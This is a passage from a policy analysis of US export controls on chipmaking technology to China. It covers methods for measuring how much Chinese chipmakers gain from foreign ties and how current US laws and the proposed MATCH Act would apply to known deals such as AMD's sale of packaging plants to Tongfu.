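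The case for tighter controls, which McGuire and the House Select Committee support, starts from China's long-standing goal of replacing foreign suppliers. If China will replace them as soon as it can, foreign sales only give its chipmakers better machines until then. Chinese officials have treated foreign technology as a way to build a domestic industry. Hu Qili, then the minister responsible for the sector, said in 2000 that China could not succeed by developing chips in isolation, and pointed to South Korean companies that had grown by working with American and Japanese ones. American Affairs, which is more sceptical of the controls, describes Western DUV machines as a bridge to production with only Chinese tools.

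ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimated that American firms would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year if all chip trade with China stopped. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion of this, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms $9 billion. The model assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop companies elsewhere from taking over these sales. ITIF estimated each country's gain from its existing share of the world market, so the figure for China is probably too low, because Chinese buyers now have strong reasons to favour Chinese suppliers. The model covers chips but not chipmaking tools.

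It is less clear that lost sales have reduced American research so far. A 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms found no harm to innovation, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in investment in buildings and equipment, though they did not measure research spending. These findings may be too early to show harm to toolmakers, because exceptional orders from China kept their revenue up in 2023 and 2024. However, Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that the controls have already done major damage to American toolmakers.

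The argument that sales keep China dependent was strongest before 2022. SMIC's preference for American tools held Naura back, as the former Naura employee's account shows. But Chinese fabs no longer trust American suppliers to stay, and the domestic-tool requirement also limits what they can buy for mature lines. If Washington lifted its controls on etching tools, Lam would win back some orders, but probably not enough to stop Chinese fabs from developing alternatives.

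The claim that China would replace foreign suppliers anyway is weakest for lithography, where China could not replace them for many years. This strengthens the case for restricting lithography, because the controls deny Chinese fabs a machine they cannot get elsewhere. In cleaning or etching, a ban harms the fabs less and shifts more business to Chinese toolmakers. A policy that treats all chipmaking tools alike will therefore be wrong for some of them.

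Yoon and colleagues (2026), cited in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), use game theory to study how supply chains adapt to controls that are too strict or too loose. Game theory models decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. An example with invented numbers shows why the right level of control is hard to find. Suppose a fab can qualify a Chinese tool as a backup for $50 million, and would lose $400 million if it were cut off from its foreign supplier without a backup. Qualifying the tool is worthwhile if the fab thinks the chance of a cut-off is above one in eight.

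If controls are loose and the risk of a cut-off is 5 percent, the fab buys all the foreign machines it wants and does not give the Chinese toolmaker a trial. Under a complete ban, the fab loses those machines and has to work with the Chinese toolmaker. At a 30 percent risk, the fab pays for a trial of the Chinese machines as a backup and keeps buying foreign ones until the cut-off comes. For a government that wants to slow China, this can be worse than either a reliable supply or a firm ban, because the Chinese fab and toolmaker both gain. Repeated warnings, delays and temporary licences can create this kind of risk.

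The value of a delay also depends on what happens during it. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, describes how writers on AI disagree about this. Nathan Lambert stresses that controls, if they work, greatly reduce the amount of AI that China can run. Ben Thompson doubts their long-term value, because China will probably develop its own chipmaking if the most important advances in AI take ten years or more. Dylan Patel expects the restrictions to help China win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term". By this reasoning, someone who expects decisive advances within a few years can accept stronger Chinese toolmakers in the 2030s in exchange for a smaller Chinese supply of AI chips now.

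## How the benefit to China could be measured

Whether to cut a business tie depends partly on how much Chinese chipmaking gains from it. The usual figures in public debate, such as exports, market shares and patent counts, do not answer this directly. The quantity wanted is a difference:

benefit = Chinese capability with the tie − Chinese capability without it

Analysts can observe the first term, at least in principle. The second is the counterfactual, which they have to estimate.

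### Choosing a unit

Analysts could express the benefit in wafers per month, yield or months gained, and the same business tie can look very different depending on the unit. Suppose a Chinese fab starts a new process in January 2026 with a foreign partner's help and reaches its full output of 10,000 wafers a month a year later. Without that help, it would have started in January 2027 and increased output at the same pace. The benefit in January 2027 is 10,000 wafers a month. By January 2028 it is zero, because the fab would have reached full output by then on its own. The gain in time is 12 months on both dates, and by January 2028 the fab has made 120,000 more wafers than it would have alone.

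Wafer counts can also be misleading without yield, the share of chips that work. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month with a 30 percent yield makes no more working chips than one that starts 5,000 with a 60 percent yield.

Measuring the benefit to China requires first deciding what matters. Someone worried about military AI in the next three years would count working AI processors up to a certain date, while someone worried about China's long-run independence would care more about how many months sooner it learned a process, even an old one. The Yale economist Goldberg (2023) similarly argued that economists must define supply-chain resilience, and settle how much of it a society wants, before they can measure it.

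Trade value is a poor stand-in for any of these units. AMD's perpetual technology licence to Tongfu's plants carries no fee, so a count of licence payments would value it at zero. A fab's $50 million order for standard power supplies would look far more important, even if the fab could have bought the same equipment from ten other companies. Price doesn't measure what the buyer would have been unable to do without the purchase. Trade value can even fall while Chinese capability grows, as it did when Lam stopped servicing its machines at some Chinese fabs and Naura learned to make the replacement parts.

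The people best placed to estimate how a Chinese chipmaker would have done without foreign help often have an interest in the answer. STMicroelectronics wanted to show that Hua Hong already had a comparable process, and a Chinese firm seeking state funds may want to show that it needed no help. An outside engineer might judge that a fab would have taken 6 to 30 months longer without help. Reporting that whole range is more honest than giving only the 18-month midpoint, because the range may include both trivial and serious benefits.

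### Counting inputs at every stage

Trade economists have a well-developed method for the related problem of measuring how much of a product comes from China, including the parts inside its parts. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) applied it to American manufacturing. The paper distinguishes "face value" exposure, which counts only what a factory buys directly from a country, from "look-through" exposure, which also counts that country's inputs at every earlier stage. If an American toolmaker buys a pump from a Canadian firm that bought the motor from China, the face-value measure counts only the purchase from Canada, while the look-through measure also counts the Chinese motor.

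Following each part back through individual companies soon becomes impossible. Baldwin and colleagues cite an estimate that General Motors had 856 direct suppliers and 18,000 more behind them. Input-output analysis avoids this problem by grouping companies into sectors and using a single formula:

total requirements = (I − A)^-1

A is a square table with one row and one column for every sector in every country. The number in row i and column j is the value of goods that sector j buys directly from sector i to make one dollar of output. I is the identity matrix, a table of the same size with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. It acts like the number 1 in ordinary arithmetic, and here it represents the finished product itself. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, the counterpart of dividing by a number.

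The formula works because the inverse equals the infinite sum I + A + A² + A³ + … . A gives the direct inputs, A² the inputs to those inputs, and A³ the inputs one stage further back. The terms shrink because each sector spends less on inputs than its output is worth, so the sum is finite. Each number in the result is the total output one sector must produce, across all stages, for another to deliver one dollar of finished goods.

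Baldwin and colleagues found that China supplied 5.1 percent of the American vehicle industry's manufactured inputs in 2018 on a look-through basis, which includes Chinese content in inputs bought from other suppliers. The face-value figure, which counts only direct purchases, was 1.2 percent. For machinery, the sector closest to chipmaking tools, the figures were 4.9 and 1.4 percent, and the averages across 17 manufacturing sectors were 3.5 and about 1 percent. Direct trade figures therefore miss most of the Chinese content, though the total is still modest because American factories buy over 80 percent of their industrial inputs at home.

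The same calculation, run in the other direction, could estimate how much of a Chinese-made etching machine comes from Japan or the United States. The available tables are too coarse for this because they put an etching machine in the same sector as a tractor, and the edition that Baldwin and colleagues used ends in 2018. The method also ignores how easily a buyer could switch suppliers, so a metal bracket counts as much as a lens of equal price.

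### One order measured three ways

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on the measure. An American toolmaker that buys $100 million of parts a year from a plant in China moves the order to a Chinese-owned plant in Malaysia. The Malaysian plant spends $70 million on inputs, and the other $30 million covers wages, other local costs and profit. It buys 60 percent of its inputs, or $42 million, from China. The remaining $28 million goes to suppliers in Malaysia and Japan, which spend a quarter of that, or $7 million, on Chinese inputs.

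| Measure | Calculation | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping origin | All $100 million of parts leave from Malaysia | 0 percent |
| Look-through content | $42 million bought directly plus $7 million through other suppliers | 49 percent |
| Ownership | The Chinese parent owns the plant that receives all $100 million | 100 percent |

The input-output formula gives the same 49 percent. For each dollar of parts, A contains 0.42 for direct Chinese inputs, and A² contains 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.07 for Chinese inputs to the other suppliers. The example assumes the Chinese suppliers buy nothing from one another. In reality they would, and the formula would count some value more than once. Economists therefore often adjust the total to include only the value added at each stage.

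Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos argue in *Horses for Courses* that different indicators suit different questions and can give qualitatively different answers. A customs officer applying a tariff needs to know where the parts come from, although tariff law has its own tests for this. For a toolmaker worried that Beijing might block exports, the 49 percent figure is the relevant one. Ownership is the most relevant of the three measures to Chinese know-how, but the 100 percent figure overstates how much money reaches the parent.

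The benefit from the move depends on what would have happened if the Chinese company had refused to move, which none of the three percentages measures. Suppose the toolmaker would have given the order to a Japanese firm that buys $9 million of Chinese inputs. The move then preserved $40 million of sales for suppliers in China, as well as the parent's profit. Whether those sales improve China's chipmaking capability depends on what the suppliers sell. The $40 million might pay for steel frames, which China has in abundance, or for ceramic parts that Chinese toolmakers struggle to make.

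### Mapping who supplies whom

Data on individual companies can show connections that are not visible in sector tables. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, built a map of the chip industry from companies' websites. They started with about 21,000 chip-related companies in a business database and collected archived copies of their web pages from 2015 to 2025. They then used a language model to identify supply, partnership and ownership links from the pages that mentioned other chip companies. The map covers more than 1,300 companies.

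In a check against pages labelled by people, 88 percent of the pages the model marked as describing a business relationship did describe one, and the model found 70 percent of all such pages. Among companies that appear in both the map and S&P Capital IQ, a widely used commercial database, 78 percent of the map's supply links were missing from the database.

Köse and colleagues found that links between Chinese and American companies fell sharply in 2024 and 2025, which they attribute to trade restrictions and geopolitical tension. Some companies may have ended the relationships, but others may only have stopped advertising them, and website data can't distinguish the two. This is a serious weakness for studying export controls because companies have the most reason to keep quiet about their most sensitive ties. Tax records from a few countries show that companies average 30 to 50 links each,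 far more than they declare online.

The map also lacks the value and exact duration of each link, so a ten-year supply contract looks the same as a single order. Links to large groups are also hard to locate. Samsung, for example, uses one website for its worldwide business, so a supplier that names Samsung as a customer might serve Xi'an, South Korea or both.

Researchers can simulate a policy's effects on a supply chain network. *Structural Consequences of Policy-Based Interventions on the Global Supply Chain Network* (Karbevska, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for electric vehicles, using data on 18,833 companies. In its "China+1" scenario, each company that buys a product from China looks for an additional supplier elsewhere. Companies in North America could find one for all but 13 products. Semiconductors were among the industries most affected. When the simulation instead required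 North American companies to buy everything within North America, the number of products without a supplier rose to 503. Adding suppliers outside China is therefore much easier than moving whole supply chains to North America, at least in this industry.

The simulation does not measure gains or losses to China. It adds new suppliers without removing the Chinese ones, and it does not account for whether the new suppliers have spare capacity or how long they would take to qualify. It also sorts companies by location, so a Chinese-owned plant in Malaysia could count as an alternative to China.

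A version that measured benefit would start from Chinese fabs and remove one foreign partner at a time. Suppose a Korean company in Wuxi cleans machine parts for three Chinese fabs, and local competitors have the spare capacity to take over 70 percent of the work. If the fabs can't run without clean parts, removing the Korean company would cut their output by up to 30 percent until someone built more capacity. The benefit of having the company there would be that loss multiplied by the number of months it lasted. The calculation needs data on capacities and qualification times, which neither of these studies has.

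### Patents, engineers and dismantled chips

Patents are public, dated and easy to count. An analyst can check whether a Chinese firm cites a foreign partner's patents more often after a deal, or whether the two firms begin to file patents together. Joint patents are good evidence that engineers from both firms worked on the same problem. But patents do not include the process settings that companies keep secret.

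Patent citations are particularly unreliable in China. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, point out that patents filed at the Chinese patent office tend to cite Chinese-language papers, whatever the inventors relied on. Researchers often avoid this problem by studying only the Chinese patents that inventors also filed in the United States or Europe, but these are about 1 percent of the total.

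Researchers compared the wording of Chinese patents with that of earlier scientific papers from around the world. They translated the titles and summaries of 6.7 million patents, picked out scientific phrases and searched for the same phrases in the papers. In 2000, Chinese papers accounted for 1 percent of the matches and American papers for 32 percent. By 2025, the shares were 26 and 17 percent. Chinese papers also accounted for more matches than American ones in semiconductors.

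Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting access to American science is becoming less effective. Their results support this for newer ideas. Among phrases less than ten years old, 46 percent first appeared in Chinese papers and 12 percent in American ones. For older phrases, the figures were 3 percent and 41 percent. But the method traces published science, which anyone can read, and is a poor measure of a fab's dependence on a Dutch service engineer. A Chinese patent on lithography could share every phrase with Chinese papers even though its inventors tested the idea on an ASML machine.

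Staff moves are a more direct measure of the transfer of know-how. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps moves between AI companies and reviews evidence that firms gain technical knowledge by hiring from knowledgeable employers. It argues that where new staff come from may matter as well as how many there are. Online profiles could supply the missing employment histories of engineers who left Samsung's Xi'an plant, if those engineers keep public profiles.

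Patent records offer another way to trace employees' moves, because they name the inventors and usually their employer. *Should auld acquaintance be forgot* (2012), a study of the semiconductor industry, uses them to examine whether knowledge also flows back to the company that lost the employee. This matters for measuring the benefit because former colleagues may keep exchanging ideas in both directions. But patent records cover only people who patent, so they may miss a technician who knows how to fix a drifting etching machine.

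A large number of employee moves is not enough to show a large transfer of knowledge. Strider Technologies, an American intelligence firm, counted more than 30,000 employees who left European technology companies for Chinese-headquartered ones over 20 years, as van Gerven reports in *Chinese tech expats in Europe are on a mission*. The count covers the whole technology sector and does not record what anyone knew or later did. A study of Chinese listed companies, summarised in VoxChina's *Returnees and Innovation*, found that companies employing more technologists returning from abroad filed more patents, but returning managers made no difference. An analyst should therefore at least separate engineers from managers. Even then, the link may arise partly because companies already planning more research hire more engineers.

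Plant closures could help researchers tell whether hiring foreign engineers improves Chinese fabs or whether fabs that are already growing hire more of them. When a foreign plant shuts, its engineers leave because they lost their jobs, not because a growing Chinese competitor recruited them. If nearby Chinese fabs then improve faster than similar fabs elsewhere, the engineers are a plausible cause. But the fabs might also have bought the plant's machines, so researchers would need to know who took over the equipment.

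In a teardown, a laboratory opens a chip, photographs its layers under an electron microscope and measures its features. This can reveal which generation of process made the chip and sometimes which company, as when analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei processor. Teardowns are therefore very good for establishing what China can do now, the first half of the benefit formula. They do not show yield, because a working chip looks the same whether 20 or 80 percent of the others on its wafer failed. They also cannot show who taught the engineers to make the chip.

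### Comparing firms with and without the tie

The methods above mostly describe what happened. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, an analyst needs a control group, as in the studies of joint ventures and of the 2007 American export rule. Suppose a Chinese fab takes a foreign partner and its yield rises from 70 to 82 percent, while yield at a similar fab without a partner rises from 68 to 75 percent. Yield rose 12 percentage points at the first fab and 7 at the second, so the estimated effect of the partner is 5 points.

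Such comparisons work best with hundreds of firms, because luck and local differences then tend to average out. China has only a few advanced fabs, and none closely matches SMIC's largest 7-nanometre line.

Spillover can hide part of the benefit, as in the study of Chinese carmakers. If the fab without a partner hired two engineers from the partnered fab, and they were responsible for 3 of its 7 points, the partner's real effect on the partnered fab was 8 points, not 5.

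*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) applies the method to patent applications, comparing technology fields that American restrictions affected with fields they did not. American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the affected fields relative to the others. This suggests that American companies brought less new technology to China, or at least protected less of it there, but it does not show that Chinese firms were less capable as a result. The study also suggests that a shrinking American market weakened some Chinese firms' incentive to innovate and reduced their patenting in all overseas markets. Overseas markets other than the United States would therefore make a poor control group.

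Comparisons within one company could avoid some of these difficulties. Hua Hong, for example, has its own 40-nanometre process as well as the one from STMicroelectronics. If yields on its own process began to rise faster after ST's engineers arrived, that would be fairly strong evidence of learning, especially if the improvements were in manufacturing steps that both processes share. This comparison would require Hua Hong's internal yield data, which the company has no reason to publish.

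### How much learning crosses borders

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to measure learning between chipmakers. It uses the prices that chip designers paid foundries for wafers between 2004 and 2019, taken from 17,089 responses to an industry survey. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers made for companies without their own fabs and leaves out memory chips. It identifies the foundry's country but not the foundry, so the model treats each country as one producer.

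Chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience. The model defines a country's experience with a technology, such as 90-nanometre chips, as follows:

experience = 1 + own past output of that technology + α × own past output of other technologies + µ × other countries' past output of that technology

Here α is the value of experience with other technologies relative to direct experience, and µ is the relative value of experience abroad. If µ were zero, a Chinese foundry would learn nothing from production abroad, while if µ were 1, it would learn as much from a wafer made in Taiwan as from one of its own. In the model, cost is proportional to experience raised to a power γ, which is negative when experience lowers costs. The "learning rate" is the fraction by which cost falls when experience doubles, or 1 − 2^γ.

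In the February 2026 revision of the paper, the estimated learning rate was 4.5 percent when the model included only learning from a foundry's own output of the same technology. It rose to 12.4 percent when the model added learning from the foundry's other technologies, and to 22.3 percent when it added learning from abroad. The estimate of µ was 0.138, so a foundry learns about seven times as much from making a wafer itself as from one made abroad. But the rest of the world has often made more than seven times as many wafers as any one foundry, so learning from abroad probably matters more in total.

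These estimates can be used to calculate roughly how much a Chinese foundry gains by learning from abroad. Suppose it has made 100,000 wafers with a certain process and the rest of the world has made a million. Ignoring its other technologies, its experience is about 100,000 + 0.138 × 1,000,000 = 238,000, compared with 100,000 if it learned nothing from abroad. With γ at −0.364, its costs are about 27 percent lower than they would be without that learning. This reduction comes from all cross-border learning, so ending a single joint venture or service contract would remove only part of it.

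The evidence that chipmakers learn from producers in other countries comes mainly from prices when a country starts making a technology that others already make. China entered the market for 90-nanometre chips at lower prices than Taiwan and Japan, and its prices then fell more slowly. After controlling for wages, chip quality and lasting differences in subsidies, Goldberg and colleagues infer that Chinese producers had already learned from the leaders. They can't rule out that the government subsidised only the first years of production, which could create the same pattern, but producers in other countries that entered late also started with low prices.

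The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's standard error implies a 95 percent range for µ of roughly 0.02 to 0.25, so a foundry might learn 4 to 40 times as much from its own wafer as from a foreign one. The estimates also changed a great deal as the project developed. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, October 2025), a set of slides, gave a learning rate of 44 percent and a µ of 0.05. Both versions find that learning crosses borders, and that finding is more reliable than either estimate of µ.

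The study cannot identify how the knowledge spreads. Possible routes include foreign investment, licences, research partnerships and the hiring of foreign engineers. Customers that order from several foundries may also carry knowledge between them, and so may suppliers such as ASML. A government deciding which of these ties to cut would need to know the effect of each. The data also end in 2019, before most of the controls were introduced.

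In its history of the industry, the paper found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. It suggests that although China's subsidies were similar to other countries' relative to market size, China has struggled to reach the frontier because it had less access to foreign technology than American allies did.

### Scoring a single deal

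An official reviewing one licence or joint venture will rarely have time for an econometric study, but a short scorecard would at least make the official's reasoning explicit. The scorecard below rates each case on five criteria from 0 to 3, with higher scores meaning a greater likely benefit to restricted Chinese chipmaking.

| Criterion | Score 0 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to a bottleneck | Chinese fabs already have plenty of what the deal provides | Shortage of it limits China's output of advanced chips |
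| Know-how content | The deal provides only money or finished goods | Experienced engineers teach the partner's staff to run a process |
| Reversibility | The foreign firm can withdraw the benefit at once | The partner keeps the benefit permanently |
| Availability elsewhere | The partner could get the same thing from several other sources | No other source exists |
| Links to restricted firms | None known | The partner is itself restricted or belongs to a restricted firm |

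AMD's 2016 licence to the Tongfu plants is a useful test because its terms are fairly well known, but two careful assessors could still score its benefit to China very differently.

| Criterion | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to a bottleneck | 3, because AI processors need advanced packaging | 1, because the licensed methods do not cover interposers |
| Know-how content | 3, because AMD's later orders taught the plants more | 2, because the staff already knew most of the licensed methods |
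| Reversibility | 3, because the rights are perpetual | 3, for the same reason |
| Availability elsewhere | 2, because developing the methods alone would have taken years | 1, because Tongfu could have sought a licence from another company |
| Links to restricted firms | 2, because Tongfu reportedly served Huawei's chip-design company | 0, because the United States had not yet restricted Huawei in 2016 |
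| Total out of 15 | 13 | 7 |

If deals scoring 10 or more required a full review, the first assessor would send this deal to review and the second would approve it. Some of the disagreement comes from unclear instructions. The first assessor judged AMD's whole relationship with the plants using what is known today, while the second judged only the licence using what was known when the companies signed it. Officials could fix this by stating which contracts to assess and as of what date. The assessors would still disagree about how quickly Tongfu could have managed without AMD.

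More elaborate scoring systems can apply the same weights to thousands of items, but they also depend on judgement because someone has to choose those weights. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, used a language model to extract risks and opportunities from the public documents of five chip-industry companies. Their formula multiplies a weight for the type of risk by factors for how recent it is and which past events relate to it. They chose the weights with the help of experts, giving geopolitical risks 1.4 and reputational risks 0.8, for example. The resulting rankings had an average correlation with independent expert rankings of 0.55 for risks and 0.72 for opportunities, where 1 would mean the same order.

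Adding up the five scores is also flawed because a deal brings a Chinese firm almost nothing if the firm could get the same thing from another supplier tomorrow, however much know-how the deal contains. Assessors should therefore divide the score for availability elsewhere by 3, which gives a fraction between 0 and 1, and multiply the sum of the other four scores by that fraction. The first assessor's result is then 11 × 2/3, or about 7.3, and the second's is 6 × 1/3, or 2. Even if the two agreed on the other four criteria, availability scores of 2 and 1 would make the first result double the second. An official with a week to investigate a deal would do best to spend most of it on availability, asking rival suppliers what they would have offered and independent engineers how long the Chinese firm would have needed alone.

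## What US law can reach

Even if US officials conclude that a deal would strengthen Chinese chipmaking, they can act only if a law covers it. Separate US laws cover exports, foreign purchases of American companies, American investment abroad and the use of federal subsidies. A business tie may fall under two or three of these laws, or none.

### Know-how and drawings

US export controls cover know-how only when it is unpublished and American. They are strictest for fabs on the Entity List, because suppliers need a licence to send them almost any such technology. The rules also apply to later transfers inside China. If AMD gave Tongfu's Suzhou plant an unpublished American test procedure, the plant would need a US licence to pass it to SMIC, though BIS would probably never hear about the transfer.

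Technology controls can also apply to suppliers that relocate. Shenyang Fortune's Singapore factory, for example, could not supply Applied Materials without authorisation. But a Japanese toolmaker could send its own drawings to the same factory without US authorisation.

The same limit applies to joint ventures. Powerchip developed its processes in Taiwan, so US rules would have covered their transfer to Nexchip only to the extent that they contained controlled American technology.

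### Applied Materials and the place of production

Moving production abroad can change which export rules apply to a machine, but the penalty against Applied Materials shows that moving only the last stage is not enough. Applied sent partly built machines from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary to be finished. Reuters reported in 2023 that the customer in the case was SMIC.

Applied's staff relied on a customs test that assigns a product's origin to the country where it was last turned into something new. US export law, however, still treats an American machine as American wherever it is sent.

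If BIS had accepted that the Korean work made the machines foreign, Applied might not have needed licences. The de minimis rule counts only American parts that need a licence for the destination country. Many ordinary parts need a licence for SMIC but not for China in general, so a $4 million Korean machine with $3 million of such parts could have had a controlled share close to zero.

If Applied's gross profit was half the sale price, its $252 million settlement was four times that profit. A penalty of that size should deter other toolmakers, but the settlement came years after the shipments and did not bring the machines back from China.

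### The 2024 rule and its exempt countries

In 2021, a toolmaker that actually designed and built its machines in South Korea would have had a stronger case than Applied. The foreign direct product rule of December 2024 removed much of that advantage. An advanced machine from South Korea, Malaysia or Singapore now generally needs a licence to go anywhere in China. Most other chipmaking tools also need one if they are going to certain listed Chinese fabs.

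This closes an important route, since toolmakers and their suppliers have been moving to Malaysia and Singapore. But the rule applies only to the machines themselves. It does not stop a toolmaker from placing orders with a Chinese-owned workshop in Penang, or cover the skills the workshop's staff learn from those orders.

The larger gap is the exemption for the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries, because of which the place of production still matters a great deal. A Chinese fab that cannot get an etching machine from a plant in Malaysia may be able to get a similar one from Japan. BIS could end the exemption by changing its own regulations, without a vote in Congress.

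### Subsidiaries of listed companies

BIS's affiliates rule would restrict companies at least half owned by listed firms. It adds listed firms' shares together, so it would cover a venture owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another. The rule is suspended, so a listed company can still trade through a subsidiary with a different name. The rule will return on 10 January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again.

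Tongfu owns 85 percent of the two former AMD plants, one of which is in Malaysia. If BIS listed Tongfu while the affiliates rule was in force, the restrictions would automatically cover both plants. While the rule is suspended, BIS would have to list the plants too.

Even if the rule were in force, companies could avoid it fairly easily. Sanan holds 51 percent of its venture with STMicroelectronics (ST). If Sanan were listed, it could take the venture below the threshold by selling two percentage points to an unlisted investor, and the venture would keep the same engineers, machines and process. The rule also doesn't apply to a company whose only tie to a listed firm is a contract.

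### The approved list of packaging firms

BIS's approved list gives TSMC and its customers a reason to avoid contract packaging firms that are not on it, such as Tongfu. The list does not affect the packaging of ordinary PC processors, and Tongfu's engineers can still learn how to handle heat and bending from that work. It also has little effect on chips that SMIC makes and a Chinese firm packages, because neither company depends on American approval for that work.

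### Foreign investment, inward and outward

The president can block a foreign purchase of an American business after a review by CFIUS, the panel that did not examine AMD's sale to Tongfu. This power sometimes reaches foreign toolmakers. In 2016 a Chinese buyer tried to acquire Aixtron, a German maker of deposition machines with a subsidiary in California. President Obama prohibited the purchase of Aixtron's American business, and the whole bid collapsed. But Chinese investors completed their purchase of Mattson that year.

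CFIUS has no comparable power over an American company that takes its technology abroad. An early draft of the 2018 foreign investment law would have let CFIUS review technology that American companies contributed to foreign partners, including through joint ventures. Companies objected, and Congress left such deals to export controls. As a result, no American agency routinely reviews a licensing deal or joint venture as a whole. BIS considers only the controlled items and technology within it.

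The Treasury's outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, fill part of this gap. They apply to American companies and investors, and to the foreign companies these control. The rules ban investment in Chinese firms that make advanced chips or do advanced packaging, and require investors to report investments in less advanced chipmaking to the Treasury. They cover joint ventures as well as purchases of shares.

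Congress has now given this programme a firmer legal basis through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act is part of the defence law signed on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Pillsbury's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions* explains that the act keeps the existing framework but adds countries and technologies. The Treasury has 450 days from the signing, or until mid-March 2027, to write the new regulations.

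AMD's 2016 deals would probably fall under these rules today. The Hygon ventures paired AMD with Chinese chip designers. The Tongfu deal was mostly a sale, but AMD kept 15 percent of each plant, which made it a joint venture too. Because the rules treat flip-chip packaging on its own as less advanced, AMD would probably have had to notify the Treasury of the Tongfu deal, but the Treasury could not have blocked it on that ground.

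The outbound investment rules apply to investment and ownership, so they do not cover ordinary loans or licences that involve no investment. An American company could license its process to a Chinese fab for a royalty instead of forming a joint venture, and only export controls would apply. The outbound rules also do not cover European and Taiwanese companies such as ST and Powerchip unless Americans control them.

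### Conditions on subsidised chipmakers

Subsidies also give the US government influence over foreign companies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays firms to build chip plants in the United States, and those that accept the money must limit what they do in China. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have all signed award agreements.

The first condition limits growth in China for ten years from the award. Under the Commerce Department's 2023 rule, a company may not build a new plant there or add clean rooms or production lines that raise an existing plant's capacity by more than 5 percent. But existing plants that make older chips, such as logic at 28 nanometres and above, can grow by up to 10 percent, and a company can build a new plant for these chips if at least 85 percent of the plant's output goes into products used in China.

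A second condition bars the company, for the term of the award, from knowingly doing joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licensing technology to one, if the technology raises national security concerns. This category covers companies on the Entity List and, more broadly, companies based in China or at least 25 percent owned by Chinese investors. If a company breaks either condition, the department can recover the whole award. A separate tax credit for American chip plants has a similar ten-year limit on expansion, and a company that breaks it must repay the credit.

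Subsidy conditions cover some of the know-how that export controls miss. If Samsung developed a memory process in South Korea without American technology, export law might let it share the process with a Chinese company, but Samsung would risk losing its subsidy. A company would have a strong reason to refuse a $100 million licence if granting it put a $4 billion award at risk.

The growth limit does less to stop a plant from becoming more advanced. Samsung's conversion of lines in Xi'an to 286-layer memory should not breach the limit if the plant's wafer capacity stays the same. Filling the empty space in Dalian with new lines probably would breach it if they raised capacity by more than 5 percent. The technology condition exempts patent licences and cross-licences, so Samsung's reported deal with YMTC would probably not put its award at risk.

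The main weakness of these conditions is that they bind only companies that accepted subsidies. AMD has no fabs to subsidise, and neither ST nor Powerchip has an American award. None of the major transfers to Chinese partners described so far came from a company bound by the conditions at the time.

### How today's rules would apply to known deals

Several of the deals predate the rules that might now restrict them. Applying today's law to them shows where the remaining gaps are.

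| Deal, if made today | American rules that could apply | What they would not reach |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's sale of two packaging plants to Tongfu | Outbound investment notice, and export licences for controlled know-how | Patent rights and the skills of the 1,700 staff |
| AMD's ventures with Hygon | Outbound investment rules, and the Entity List once a partner is listed | Designs that the partners have already learned to use |
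| Powerchip's work with Nexchip | Export licences for some American tools and technology | Taiwanese processes and engineers |
| ST's transfer of a process to Hua Hong | Export licences for controlled American technology within it | ST's own know-how, and its orders |
| Xperi's patent licence to YMTC | None, unless it came with unpublished technology | The patent rights |
| ASML's servicing of DUV machines | Export licences for some American parts and technology | Most work by Dutch and Chinese engineers |
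| A Chinese-owned parts plant in Singapore | Export licences for American drawings | Orders from Japanese and European toolmakers |

Congress's main proposal for closing these gaps, the MATCH Act, concentrates on tools, parts and servicing.

### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026. Officials would have 60 days to list the chipmaking tools and facilities that the act covers, and would immediately begin pressing allied governments to control them as strictly as the United States does. After 150 days, officials would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had done so, or name those that had not.

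If any country's export controls fell short, the United States would have to extend its own controls to chipmaking tools made there. It could claim jurisdiction over the tools directly, or restrict how foreign toolmakers use American components. The second method could work against ASML, whose subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for lithography in California. The United States could let Cymer keep supplying ASML on condition that ASML did not ship machines containing those light sources to China.

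The bill would allow one extension of up to 90 days if an ally was taking concrete steps. If it became law on 31 December 2026, the first deadline would be 30 May 2027 and the last possible one 28 August. Chinese fabs could use those months to buy more machines, as they did before the Dutch restrictions of late 2023. Before granting the extension, officials would have to explain how they would prevent such stockpiling.

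It would then lift the added controls for any ally that adopted equivalent ones, and restore them if the ally later weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

### Zero de minimis and the definition of servicing

The U.S. House of Representatives' April text of the bill would apply to foreign-made items with any controlled American content. It would cover a $4 million inspection machine from Malaysia even if the machine's only controlled American part were worth $400.

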